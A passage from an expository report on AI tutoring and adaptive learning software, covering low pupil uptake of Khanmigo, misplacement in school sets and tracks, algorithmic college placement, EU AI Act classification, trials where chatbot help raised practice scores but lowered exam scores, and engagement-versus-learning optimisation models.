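Scheduling class time for the software doesn't guarantee learning, though. *Are Public Schools Ready to Integrate Math Classes with Khan Academy?* (Ferman, Finamor and Lima, 2019) reports a randomized trial in Brazilian primary schools where teachers replaced one mathematics lesson a week with a Khan Academy session in the computer lab. Pupils' attitudes to mathematics improved, but on average their performance did not. In a trial in Arlington, coaching teachers to use Khan Academy had no significant average effect on state test scores in grades 3 to 8, according to the research network J-PAL. More use isn't always enough either. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment in American primary schools in which human tutors persuaded pupils to use a reading program more, but the pupils' reading didn't improve.

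Pupils ignored Khanmigo even in a supervised session with the tutor one click away, so scheduling can't explain why. Oreopoulos told the education news site Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen pupil, but most pupils don't use it that way. Khan said in the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet* (2026) that if he sat at the back of a classroom and waited for students to seek help, some would but most wouldn't.

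Some of that silence is reasonable. A pupil who spots a slip in her own subtraction doesn't need a conversation about it, yet Oreopoulos and Low would count that session among those with a mistake. In other cases, pupils aren't really choosing to stay silent. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, says in the same article that students aren't good at asking questions. A pupil can't ask a useful question about equivalent fractions unless she knows that fractions are the problem. Strong pupils are more likely to know this, so a tutor that waits for questions probably helps them more, even if everyone has equal access.

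Poor design can also discourage pupils who are willing to try, especially those who need the most help. Stacy Marple, a researcher quoted by Holt, watched a seventh grader click each answer in turn because the girl didn't understand the wording of the question and the program gave her no way to look it up. In another class, pupils avoided the explanatory videos because the program counted watching one as a hint and took away points.

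Small design changes may not be enough to get pupils to use an AI tutor more. In January 2026, during the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open automatically, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. A stronger change did better in a small companion experiment in the same district, using software the researchers had built. The chatbot started the conversation, and pupils had to answer correctly before moving on. They worked more slowly but more accurately, and a week later they did slightly better on similar problems without help, although the estimate of that last difference was imprecise.

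Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only about 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it, and describes a redesign that was due to reach all its partner districts in summer 2026. The new version offers unprompted help during a problem and can suggest a review of earlier skills. It also asks students to explain how they reached an answer, though they can still decline, as Khan notes in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*. If weak students decline more often than strong ones, a better tutor could raise average results while widening the gap between the two groups. Developers can check for this by reporting use and gains for each starting level.

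## Whether an early placement can be undone

Breaking results down by starting level helps only if the starting level is right. A pupil who starts too low loses little if the level is corrected within weeks. If the correction takes years, the pupil may miss so much material that the low level becomes accurate.

### How a small error grows

Suppose a school places two pupils who are equally good at mathematics in different classes by chance. The higher-level class covers one year of material each year, and the lower-level class covers 0.8. The pupils are 0.2 years of material apart after one year and a full year apart after five.

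Now suppose the school retests its pupils at the end of each year, and each retest has a one in two chance of moving the misplaced pupil up. She is certain to spend the first year in the lower class. Her chance of still being there is 1/2 in the second year, 1/4 in the third, and so on:

expected gap = 0.2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16) = 0.39 years

| Chance of moving up at each annual retest | Expected years in the lower class, out of five | Expected gap after five years |
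|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 1.00 years |
| 2% | 4.8 | 0.96 years |
| 25% | 3.1 | 0.61 years |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.39 years |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.20 years |

Even with a 50% chance of moving each year, how much such pupils lose would depend a good deal on luck. Half would move after one year and lose 0.2 years, but one in sixteen would stay for all five years and lose a full year.

The pupil's chance of moving up may also fall over time, because the lower class doesn't cover some of the material on the test. After three years she is 0.6 years behind, and a test that places her below the upper class is correct. If her chance of moving halves at each retest, from 1/2 to 1/4 and so on, the expected gap rises to 0.50 years. So an early retest helps more than a late one.

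Real losses can be smaller than in this invented case. In a 2022 study by Hodgen and colleagues, English pupils in top mathematics sets were only about 0.10 standard deviations ahead of similar pupils in middle sets after two years. The invented case's calculation also assumes that a pupil who moves up never learns the material she missed.

### How often schools misplace pupils

In *The misallocation of students to academic sets in maths*, Connolly, Taylor and colleagues compared the maths sets of 9,301 pupils in 46 English secondary schools with the pupils' scores in the national tests at the end of primary school. They worked out which set each pupil would have been in if the school had kept its sets the same size but filled them strictly in order of score, then counted the pupils whose actual set was different.

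In one school, for example, 17 pupils had the same score, which was high enough for the top set. Eleven went into the top set and six into the middle one, so those six counted as misplaced. The researchers treated pupils tied for the last places in a set as borderline and left them out of the main count.

Across all the schools, 31.2% of pupils were in the wrong set by this standard. About half of them were placed too high and half too low, as expected when sets have a fixed number of places. The table shows how this varied between groups. The figures for Black and Asian pupils combine several smaller groups.

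| Pupils | Placed too low | Placed too high |
|---|---|---|
| Boys | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Girls | 17.9% | 14.7% |
| White | 13.9% | 15.1% |
| Asian | 19.4% | 13.9% |
| Black | 28.5% | 12.3% |
| Ever eligible for free school meals | 18.7% | 18.8% |
| Never eligible | 13.9% | 14.4% |

After adjusting for the other characteristics, Connolly and colleagues found that the odds of being placed too low were 2.4 times as high for Black pupils as for White pupils, 1.7 times as high for Asian pupils, and 1.5 times as high for girls as for boys. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so comparing odds makes differences look larger than comparing percentages does. In the table, Black pupils are about twice as likely as White pupils to be placed too low.

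The pattern was different for poorer pupils. Schools more often placed them too low, but also more often too high. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that family background affected misplacement. Poorer pupils were still more likely to be in low sets, but mainly because they arrived with lower scores.

"Misplaced" is a strong word for pupils whose placement disagrees with one test. Many schools give their own tests because they suspect primary schools of coaching pupils for the national ones, so some of the differences may be sensible corrections. But corrections for random test errors should affect all groups about equally, and these differences didn't. Connolly and colleagues also cite evidence that the national primary tests predict exam results at sixteen at least as well as some of the tests that schools buy.

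The figures for ethnicity are the least certain, because the researchers had no ethnicity data for 38% of the pupils. A low placement also did not always lead to poor results later. Black African pupils were among the pupils schools most often placed too low, yet nationally they do better than White British pupils in exams at sixteen.

The 46 schools were the comparison group in the English trial of ways to improve setting, and they kept their usual practices. They had agreed to take part, so they may have placed pupils more carefully than most schools.

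Connolly and colleagues recorded pupils' sets only once, in November of the first year. Some schools may have moved misplaced pupils by Christmas, and others may never have moved them.

### Germany's second chance

More is known about movement between tracks in Germany, where families and teachers choose one of three types of school when a child is about ten. According to *The Long-Term Effects of Early Track Choice* (Dustmann, Puhani and Schönberg, 2017), the high track leads to university and the other two mainly to apprenticeships, and typically only about 2% of pupils switch during the first five or six years. Most pupils are presumably in a suitable track and have no reason to switch, so the rate could be higher among misplaced pupils.

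The tracks differ enough for a wrong placement to matter. Ninth graders in high-track schools score, on average, about 1.7 standard deviations higher in mathematics than those in low-track schools. High-track pupils study exponential functions, while some low-track schools teach no functions at all.

Adults who completed the medium track earn about 16% more than those who completed the low one, and the high track is associated with a further 23%. But these differences include the effects of whatever led the pupils into different tracks. To isolate the effect of the track, Dustmann and colleagues used dates of birth. Children born just after the cut-off date for starting school begin almost a year later than those born just before it, so they are among the oldest in their class and more likely to get into a higher track. If the track affects adult life, people born just after the cut-off should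 do better on average.

They didn't. Among people born between 1961 and 1976, birth on either side of the cut-off made no difference to wages, employment or occupation.

Dustmann and colleagues attribute this to pupils switching tracks later. At fifteen or sixteen, many pupils from the lower tracks moved into schools that could lead to university. Some of these schools specialized in subjects such as business or health, which could restrict what a pupil studied afterwards. Universities had to admit applicants mainly on their grades, whichever kind of school they came from.

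Many high-track pupils also moved in the other direction, by not enrolling at university after finishing school. Because pupils moved both ways, an early place in the higher track made hardly any difference to whether those near the line between two tracks eventually completed an apprenticeship or a degree.

This is encouraging for the misplaced pupil in the arithmetic above. Even five years in a lower track need not affect a career if the pupil can move up afterwards and has enough schooling left to catch up. But the finding applies only to pupils near the borderline between tracks, and a very able child in the low track might have lost much more. Dustmann and colleagues also say their method gives a lower bound on the effect of the higher track, so a result of zero doesn't rule out some benefit.

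Countries can also reduce early errors by sorting pupils later, as Finland and Sweden have done. Dustmann and colleagues treat studies of such reforms as complementary to theirs. Those studies can show who gains or loses when a country delays tracking, but not what happens to a misplaced pupil in a tracked system.

### An algorithm in place of a placement test

American community colleges, which offer two-year programs to almost anyone who has finished high school, sort students again on arrival. Those who do badly on a placement test take remedial courses, which cost tuition but earn no credit toward a degree. At two-year colleges, 68% of first- and second-year students in 2011–12 had taken at least one remedial course.

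Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024), in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, tested a different way of placing them. The experiment covered 12,526 new students at seven colleges in New York State from 2016 to 2018. For each college and subject, the researchers used the records of earlier students to build a formula of this kind:

predicted chance of a C or better = a + b × high school grades + c × placement test score + other terms

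The letters a, b and c are numbers that best fit the earlier students' results. The other terms varied by college and included the years since high school and the type of diploma. One college's formula left out the placement test.

Among earlier students who had taken the college-level courses, placement scores typically explained about 10% of the variation in who passed mathematics and less than 1% in who passed English. Adding high school grades explained roughly another 10% in both subjects.

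Each college then used spreadsheets from the researchers to choose the minimum predicted chance of passing college-level English that would let a student skip the remedial course. In a hypothetical example, under the existing test, 40% of students were placed in college-level English, and 60% of those passed. Admitting everyone with a predicted chance of at least 45% would place 75% of students in the course, with the same pass rate. The pass rate can stay at 60% because most of the admitted students have a much better chance than the minimum. The colleges generally set their minimums to keep pass rates unchanged.

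A random draw decided whether the formula or the test alone placed each student, and neither students nor teachers knew which. The formula changed 23% of mathematics placements, two thirds of them upward. In English it changed 55%, nine tenths of them upward. The next table shows the effect on all students in the first term, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|
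| Placed in the college-level course | +6.6 | +32 |
| Enrolled in it | +2.6 | +13.6 |
| Passed it | +1.9 | +7 |

Students placed by the formula attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits than those placed by the test, who averaged 3.5. They also earned 0.56 more college credits, or 1.3 more if the formula placed them in both subjects. Both groups passed about the same share of the college credits they attempted, 63% with the formula and 64% with the test. Bergman and colleagues report that the overall pattern held after two and a half years for the earliest group of students.

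In English, enrollment rose by 13.6 points and passing by 7, so although the pass rate held steady, on balance only about half of the additional students passed in their first term. The historical rate was about 61%. The remedial course might have been better for those who failed, though they might have failed later anyway.

Part of the benefit may have come simply from admitting more students. If English test scores barely predict who passes, a college could lower its cut-off on the same test and admit more students without much change in the pass rate. But the formula was also better at choosing between students. Students whom only the formula would have admitted passed 12 percentage points more often in English, and 10 points more often in mathematics, than those whom only the test would have admitted.

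Every group the researchers examined gained access to college-level courses, and most of the gaps they compared narrowed or stayed about the same. Women gained more than men in mathematics, and Black students gained more than White students in English. Remedial credits fell more for lower-income students than for others. The exception was in mathematics, where Hispanic students gained fewer places than White students and the gap between them widened.

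Bergman and colleagues also compared students who would have performed equally well in the college-level course. Among them, the test placed several under-represented groups lower than other students, and it did this much more than the formula, which did not use race or sex.

Students saved about $150 on average, mostly because they took fewer remedial courses. In its first year, the new system cost about $140 more per student than the test, partly because staff had to type in high school records by hand. After that, it cost about $40 per student to run.

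The researchers also estimated which course would help each student more, not just whether the student was likely to pass. By their estimate, the remedial course was the better choice for only 10% of students in mathematics and 6% in English. A student with a 40% chance of passing the harder course can still be better off taking it right away, as many of the below-grade pupils in California's supported algebra classes were.

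### What the records leave out

The colleges had no college-level grades for the earlier students they had sent to remedial courses. So the formula had to predict how such students would do from the results of students who had scored higher on the test. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

The experiment made the resulting error measurable because the two methods often placed similar students in different courses. Missing results nearly doubled the prediction error in English but made almost no difference in mathematics. A formula that seems accurate on a college's own records may therefore be much less accurate for the students it could newly admit, and the college can't detect this from those records alone.

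Adaptive software can have the same problem, since it normally has answers only to questions it selected. This matters least when all the questions lie on one scale of difficulty, because correct answers to easy questions then raise the estimate of the learner's ability until harder questions appear.

Fixed prerequisites are a greater risk. Suppose a program opens its unit on ratios only to pupils who have mastered equivalent fractions. A boy who learned ratios by helping in his family's bakery keeps making mistakes with the way the program writes fractions. While he does, he gets no ratio problems, so more practice gives the program no evidence that he could solve one.

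Developers could reduce this risk by including some questions above a pupil's estimated level. If a pupil answers 40 questions a week and one in 20 comes from a later unit, the pupil has two chances a week to show that the estimate is too low. The program shouldn't lower its estimate much when a pupil gets one of these wrong. A test that lets pupils skip a unit would also give them this chance, at least if they are confident enough to take it.

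### Whether software is easier to reverse

With that safeguard, software should correct a wrong placement faster than a school can. If a program reassessed the misplaced pupil every week of a 40-week school year, with the same one-in-two chance of moving her up each time, she would spend about two weeks at the lower level. She would lose about 0.01 years of material, compared with 0.39 under annual retesting.

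Another advantage of software is that it can give harder work to any number of pupils on the same afternoon. A school that moves one pupil into a full top set may have to move another out, and the timetable may not allow the change.

But correcting the estimate does not teach a pupil the material she missed. A girl who has spent two years on third-grade material because of an early error can't simply move up to fifth-grade work. She needs extra time to catch up, much as German pupils used additional years of schooling to do so.

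People can also correct a placement if they know about it. A parent can ask why a child is in the fourth of five sets, but a level inside a program is easier to miss. De Barros and Ganimian deliberately kept pupils and teachers from knowing whether the exercises matched a pupil's level. An ordinary program could accidentally leave families just as unaware.

Hiding a pupil's level from classmates may spare the pupil some embarrassment, but there is much less reason to hide it from parents and teachers, who could ask for a retest. A useful report to them would give the grade level of the exercises, the units the program has skipped or not yet opened, and when the pupil is likely to reach the current year's work.

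### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the law as amended in 2026, lists four uses in education:

- deciding admission or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a person's learning
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to access
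- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a tool that places new students in beginner, intermediate or advanced classes as high-risk. Letting a teacher make the final decision does not, by itself, change that classification. High-risk systems are allowed, but providers must make sure they work accurately and as intended, assess and reduce risks to people's rights, and allow for human oversight.

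A provider can claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as organizing application files, but must document the reasons and register the system. The exemption isn't available if the system profiles individuals, which broadly means using their personal data to evaluate them automatically.

According to the draft guidelines, programs that adjust the difficulty of course materials to a student's performance should not count as high-risk, and neither should intelligent tutors that give personalized feedback. The European Commission reasons that these tools support learning as it happens and generally don't make final decisions about a student's path. If a teacher uses a program's reports to help set final grades, though, the program becomes high-risk. Programs that students choose to use on their own are not high-risk unless they lead to a recognized qualification.

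This distinction fits a program that gives a pupil two easier equations before returning to the lesson. It fits less well when hundreds of small adjustments keep a pupil away from algebra for two years, because together they can have the same effect as a low track, even though none is a placement by itself.

The law could be read more broadly, because it expressly covers evaluations used to steer learning. The guidelines narrow that part to assessments that count toward a final decision. But they also say, under the heading of educational level, that a system that chooses a student's next course or training module can be high-risk. An adaptive program that chooses whole units might or might not count as high-risk, and the final guidelines could still change how such programs are classified.

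When the Commission decides whether to add a use to the high-risk list, the Act requires it to consider how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome, whether they can realistically opt out, and whether their age makes them vulnerable. An outcome that harms someone's fundamental rights cannot count as easily reversible.

The high-risk duties for education will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards that providers were meant to follow were not ready. By October 2026, one of these standards, on how providers should manage quality, had appeared, and the rest were still in preparation.

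## When help improves practice but not learning

Adaptive programs move learners up or down mostly based on their answers during practice, which can be a poor guide to what they have learned. A pupil may get ten problems right because the method was on the screen a minute earlier, or because a chatbot supplied it, and be unable to solve a similar one alone a week later.

### Doing well now and knowing it later

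Psychologists distinguish *performance*, which is what a learner can do during practice, from *learning*, which is change that lasts. Pan and Bjork (2020) name two signs of learning. Retention means keeping a skill over weeks, months and years, and transfer means using it in situations unlike the practice. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning versus performance*, reviewed the research and concluded that performance is often an unreliable guide to learning.

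Bjork (2009) explains the difference with two properties of a memory. Storage strength is how well established the memory is, and retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now. When a pupil has just watched a teacher divide fractions, their memory of the method has high retrieval strength but may have almost no storage strength. The pupil looks competent because performance depends on retrieval strength. On this theory, recalling something builds more storage strength when it has become harder to recall.

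Some ways of practising make pupils do worse during practice but better later. Robert Bjork, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, called them "desirable difficulties". One is spacing, such as spreading thirty problems over three days instead of doing them in one sitting. Another is mixing, which alternates types of problem so that the pupil has to work out which method applies. A third is recall, which means closing the book and trying to remember.

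Two well-known experiments show how large the reversal can be. In 2006 Roediger and Karpicke had students read a passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. In 2007 Rohrer and Taylor taught students to calculate the volumes of four unusual solids and had them practise either one type at a time or all four mixed together.

| Way of practising | Early success | Success a week later |
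|---|---|---|
| Rereading the passage | 81% (after five minutes) | 42% |
| Recalling the passage | 75% (after five minutes) | 56% |
| One type of solid at a time | 89% (during practice) | 20% |
| All four types mixed | 60% (during practice) | 63% |

### How adaptation can remove useful difficulty

A program that chose between Rohrer and Taylor's two arrangements by counting right answers during practice would pick the worse one.

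A program with a fixed success target can make the same mistake less visibly. Suppose the target is 75%, and a teacher switches on mixed practice, which cuts a pupil's success to 60%. The pupil knows as much as before, but the Elo method lowers its estimate of the pupil's ability because of the extra wrong answers. The program then lowers the difficulty by about 0.7 units, until the pupil is back at 75%. If those easier problems came one type at a time, the pupil would get about 86% of them right.

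The standard version of Bayesian knowledge tracing has a related weakness, because it doesn't account for forgetting. Three right answers in a row on Monday can end a pupil's practice on a skill for good. A developer can avoid this by having the program test the skill again some days later and base the pupil's level on that answer.

Harder practice is not necessarily better. Recall can't strengthen a method that the pupil never understood. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, note that attempting questions before a lesson often helps even when the answers are wrong. The lesson then fills the gap, but a pupil three years behind may not be able to understand it either. In the Dutch comparison of adaptive and static practice, the adaptive version was harder and pupils succeeded less often, yet their test scores were no better.

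Adapting the difficulty can also work well. The Hechinger Report describes an experiment in an after-school Python course. An AI tutor adjusted the difficulty of problems for some students and gave the rest the same sequence. Students with adjusted problems did better on the final exam. The tutor's inventor, Angel Chung, equated the difference to six to nine months of schooling, but acknowledged the conversion was imperfect.

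Making it harder to avoid effort is a weaker measure than changing the practice itself. Savi, van Klaveren and Cornelisz (2023), in *Combating effort avoidance in computer adaptive practicing*, tested the first approach in Math Garden, a primary school program that lets children skip problems. They divided more than 150,000 children into four groups and delayed the skip button by 0, 3, 6 or 9 seconds. After 14 weeks, average learning was the same in all four groups. The delay also didn't consistently help children who skipped a lot or rushed their answers. They caution that a longer trial might find an effect. A more basic difficulty may be that a child can wait nine seconds without thinking about the problem.

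### GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

A chatbot can remove the difficulty by doing the problem for the student. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested the effects of this with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions over the term, covering about 15% of the mathematics curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

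The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only their notes and textbook. A second also had GPT Base, a plain chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4. A third had GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the full solution. Teachers had given GPT Tutor the correct answer to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
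|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

The scores for the two GPT groups are the first group's average plus the estimated effects. The often-quoted 17% loss with GPT Base is the fall from 32 to 27 points, or about 0.19 SD. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores almost unchanged, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about three points to a gain of two.

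The next table splits students at the median of their grades from the previous year.

| Effect, in points out of 100 | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base, practice | +17.8 | +10.1 |
| GPT Base, exam | −4.2 | −6.8 |
| GPT Tutor, practice | +38.0 | +34.3 |
| GPT Tutor, exam | −1.4 | +0.5 |

The difference between the halves is statistically significant only in the first row. Weaker students gained most from GPT Base while they had it, so a school looking at practice scores would have seen the achievement gap shrink. On the exam, the spread of scores was about the same as without AI.

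Bastani and colleagues think students did worse because they copied. Most students with GPT Base opened by pasting in the question or asking for the answer. By the last session, students with GPT Tutor most often opened with their own attempt. GPT Base got only about half of the problems right. Its reasoning errors lowered practice scores but didn't clearly lower scores on the matching exam problems, though there was weak evidence that its arithmetic errors did. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, which would remove that harm but make copying more rewarding.

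Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. Student satisfaction would therefore have been no better a guide to learning than practice scores.

This experiment took place in one school, and students took the exam minutes after practicing, so the exam didn't measure forgetting. We also can't determine from this experiment which part of GPT Tutor prevented the harm, because that version both withheld solutions and had access to the correct answers.

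### Tutors built to make students think

Some tutors have done more than avoid harm. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor designed for a Harvard physics course with a class in which students worked actively on problems. According to The Hechinger Report, each student learned one topic with the tutor and the other in class, either surface tension or fluid flow, with a short test before and after. Oreopoulos and Low report that the tutor roughly doubled the learning gains. In their own trial of Khanmigo, most pupils seldom wrote to it.

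The Harvard comparison was demanding, because the class already used good teaching methods. But the students took the final test straight after the lesson, when material is easy to recall however well it has been learned. They were also unusually well prepared, and would probably follow a tutor's questions more willingly than a struggling twelve-year-old.

The companion experiment to the Khanmigo trial did include a delayed test. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave more than 6,000 Tennessee middle-school pupils one class period on a practice program they had built. They randomly assigned pupils to get either an AI tutor or only worked solutions after mistakes. They separately randomized whether pupils had to get three answers in a row right before moving on, and which of two topics they practised. A test about a week later covered both topics, so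 the researchers could compare practised with unpractised material.

Without the AI tutor, the three-in-a-row rule raised the share of pupils who got three correct answers in a row in the first exercise by 29 percentage points, and pupils answered between four and five more questions. It did not raise their scores a week later. Some pupils may have reached the streak by luck or by repeating a method they soon forgot. This doesn't show that every mastery rule fails, since a stricter one in ALEKS modestly improved retention.

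Among pupils under the rule, those with the AI tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. They needed about one fewer attempt to reach a right answer but took almost three minutes longer. These figures are less reliable than the experiment's other results because the tutor also affected which pupils made mistakes.

A week later, 40.2% of the pupils with the tutor correctly answered the question on the first practised exercise, compared with 37.0% of those without it (p = 0.065). There was almost no difference on the matching question from the unpractised topic. The gain on the practised exercise is small and could be due to chance, particularly as the researchers examined several outcomes. But practising that exercise without the tutor or the rule had raised success on it by only about four points, and any tutor has little room to do more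 in one class period.

### Unaided tests after a week or more

Unrestricted AI doesn't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) studied 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool. All the students then took a short test without AI, and another about a week later.

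Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test and 5.1 points higher on a longer test a week later. Both differences equal 0.27 SD because scores on the second test were less spread out. They also broke the rules more often during the first test, which may account for up to a third of the immediate gain.

The difference in tasks may explain why these students gained while those with GPT Base lost. In Turkey, students were meant to learn by solving practice problems, which GPT-4 could solve for them. At Middlebury, students had to understand new material, and they most commonly used the chatbot to explain concepts. Using chat records, Contractor and Reyes found that about half of AI users mainly had the chatbot help them work, while a third mainly had it do the work.

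| Effect compared with students without AI (SD) | AI helped with the work | AI did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Essay quality, with AI | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Essay quality, a week later without AI | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Test score, immediately | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Test score, a week later | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The essay results show the same reversal as mixed practice, but neither essay effect a week later is statistically significant. Students also chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. When students were ranked by grades or admission test, the effect on immediate test scores was only about 0.05 SD in the lowest quarter and mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 SD in the higher quarters. Each quarter contained only about fifty students, but if the pattern is real, free access widens the gap between weaker and stronger students even when it helps on average.

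An immediate test can also miss a benefit. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2023 trial by Kazemitabaar and co-authors, in which 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned to program with or without an AI code generator. Learners who had the generator did 1.67 SD better during training but no better on an unaided test immediately afterwards. A week later they were 0.41 SD ahead on a test of modifying code, though with so few participants this difference was only marginally significant.

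Akgun and Toker waited longer and varied how students used the AI. After a lesson on statistics, 89 American undergraduates had three practice sessions with a chatbot over seven weeks. The chatbot asked one group questions adapted to their earlier answers, asked a second group a fixed list of questions without giving feedback, and let the third group ask it whatever they liked. On the final test, the groups averaged 78, 75 and 67 out of 100, respectively.

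The first group did significantly better than the third group, but not significantly better than the second. Having to recall the material may have mattered more than adapting the questions, but with only about thirty students in each group, the study can't rule out that adaptation was useful too. Akgun and Toker also left out students who didn't follow the procedure, and had no group that practised without a chatbot.

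### Years of homework

Nobody has run a randomized trial of AI homework help over several years. The longest study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 secondary pupils in a Chinese county for up to 30 months. It compared the change in pupils' results after they started using AI with the change among pupils who never used it.

Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and they spent 45 minutes on an assignment instead of 64, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Their scores on the entrance exams for high school and university also fell, with losses reaching 24% and 18% after about two years. High achievers lost more than others. About four fifths of the AI users finished homework unusually fast with high marks, which suggests copying, and this group had most of the losses. Users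 who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

These estimates are probably too large. Losing interest in school may lead pupils both to use AI for homework and to do worse in exams, and pupils reported their own starting dates. The fall in monthly exam scores is 1.4 SD, or about half that by the more usual measure for a single subject. Even the smaller figure is several times the loss in the Turkish trial. But *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar split in another set of records, where students' scores on mathematical word problems rose in unsupervised work and fell in supervised tests after ChatGPT's release.

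The Middlebury students could not save time this way. They spent about as long on the task with AI as without it, but shifted some of that time from writing to reading and searching. A pupil at home can take the finished answer and stop. In the Chinese county, a pupil who does this can lose later choices as well as knowledge, because the high-school entrance exam determines which high school a pupil attends and whether it is a vocational one.

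## Optimizing for engagement or for long-term welfare

A developer who judged AI help by homework marks in that Chinese county would have called it a success and tried to offer more of it. Many personalized programs automate this kind of judgment. They take an action, measure a signal within minutes or days, and do more of whatever raised it. If the signal is engagement, a program can drift away from what helps learners without anyone intending it.

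### How a program tunes itself

Suppose a developer sets a practice program to maximize return visits. The program gives easy items to some pupils and hard items to others, then counts how many in each group come back. If more pupils return after easy items, the program gives those more often and counts again. After a few months almost everyone gets easy items, although nobody decided that pupils should do easier work.

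This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts how it chooses actions to maximize its total reward. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) identifies delay as the central difficulty. A pupil who does 50 items a week for 40 weeks completes 2,000 items before an exam, and the single exam score doesn't show which of them helped. A return visit comes within days of the items that may have prompted it. So even a developer with no commercial interest in engagement has a technical reason to optimize for it.

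Some invented numbers show what this can cost. A week of easy items teaches 1 unit, and 95% of the learners come back the next week. A week of hard items teaches 1.6 units, but only 85% come back. Everyone attends the first week, and those who leave don't return. For each learner who starts, the average amount learned after n weeks is:

easy items: 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

hard items: 1.6 × (1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + …) = 10.67 × (1 − 0.85ⁿ)

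| Length of course | Weeks attended, easy | Weeks attended, hard | Units learned, easy | Units learned, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 8 weeks | 6.7 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| 12 weeks | 9.2 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| 20 weeks | 12.8 | 6.4 | 12.8 | 10.3 |

A program tuned for attendance always picks easy items. A program tuned for learning picks hard items if the course lasts less than about 12 weeks and easy ones if it lasts longer. If attendance is compulsory, hard items teach more at any course length. After 12 weeks, pupils learn 19.2 units with hard items and 12 with easy ones. A developer who tunes a program on home users and then sells it to schools could therefore make it too easy for classrooms, where pupils can't leave.

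In a 12-week course, six weeks of easy items followed by six weeks of hard ones teach 10.2 units on average, more than sticking to one difficulty does. Saving the hard items for later helps because learners who quit then have fewer weeks left to miss. A program tuned for attendance would never select that plan, since hard items lower attendance.

Hard items also leave a much wider gap between learners than easy items do, though average learning is nearly the same. With hard items, the 17% of learners who attend all 12 weeks learn 19.2 units, while the 15% who leave after the first week learn 1.6. With easy items, 57% attend all 12 weeks and learn 12 units.

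Engagement matters in this example because learners who leave the program learn nothing more from it. But engagement is a poor substitute for learning, because changes that keep learners attending for longer can reduce their learning by more than the extra weeks add.

### When people use more than they want

Attendance would be a better guide to people's welfare if they always did what they thought best for themselves. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models what happens when they don't. It gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping the host won't refill it. A host who judges by how much guests eat will refill the bowl.

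In the model, each person has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, the considered self wants to continue with probability q. But an item appeals to impulse with probability p, and then the person goes on to the next one regardless. Each item is worth v on average while the considered self is still interested, and nothing after that. Every item also costs W, the value of what the person could have been doing instead. For people who use the platform at all, the averages are:

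items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the person wants. The second covers the part that only impulse prolongs. With v set to 2 and W to 1, we can compare two ways of lengthening a session:

| Version | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
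| Holds the considered self's interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Appeals more to impulse | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |

Both changes lengthen the session from five items to eight, so a developer who looks only at session length can't tell them apart. If the developer keeps increasing the appeal to impulse, sessions keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.83, where engagement peaks and the user no longer benefits from the app. Beyond that point the net benefit is negative. The considered self foresees this and stops opening the app, so use falls straight to zero.

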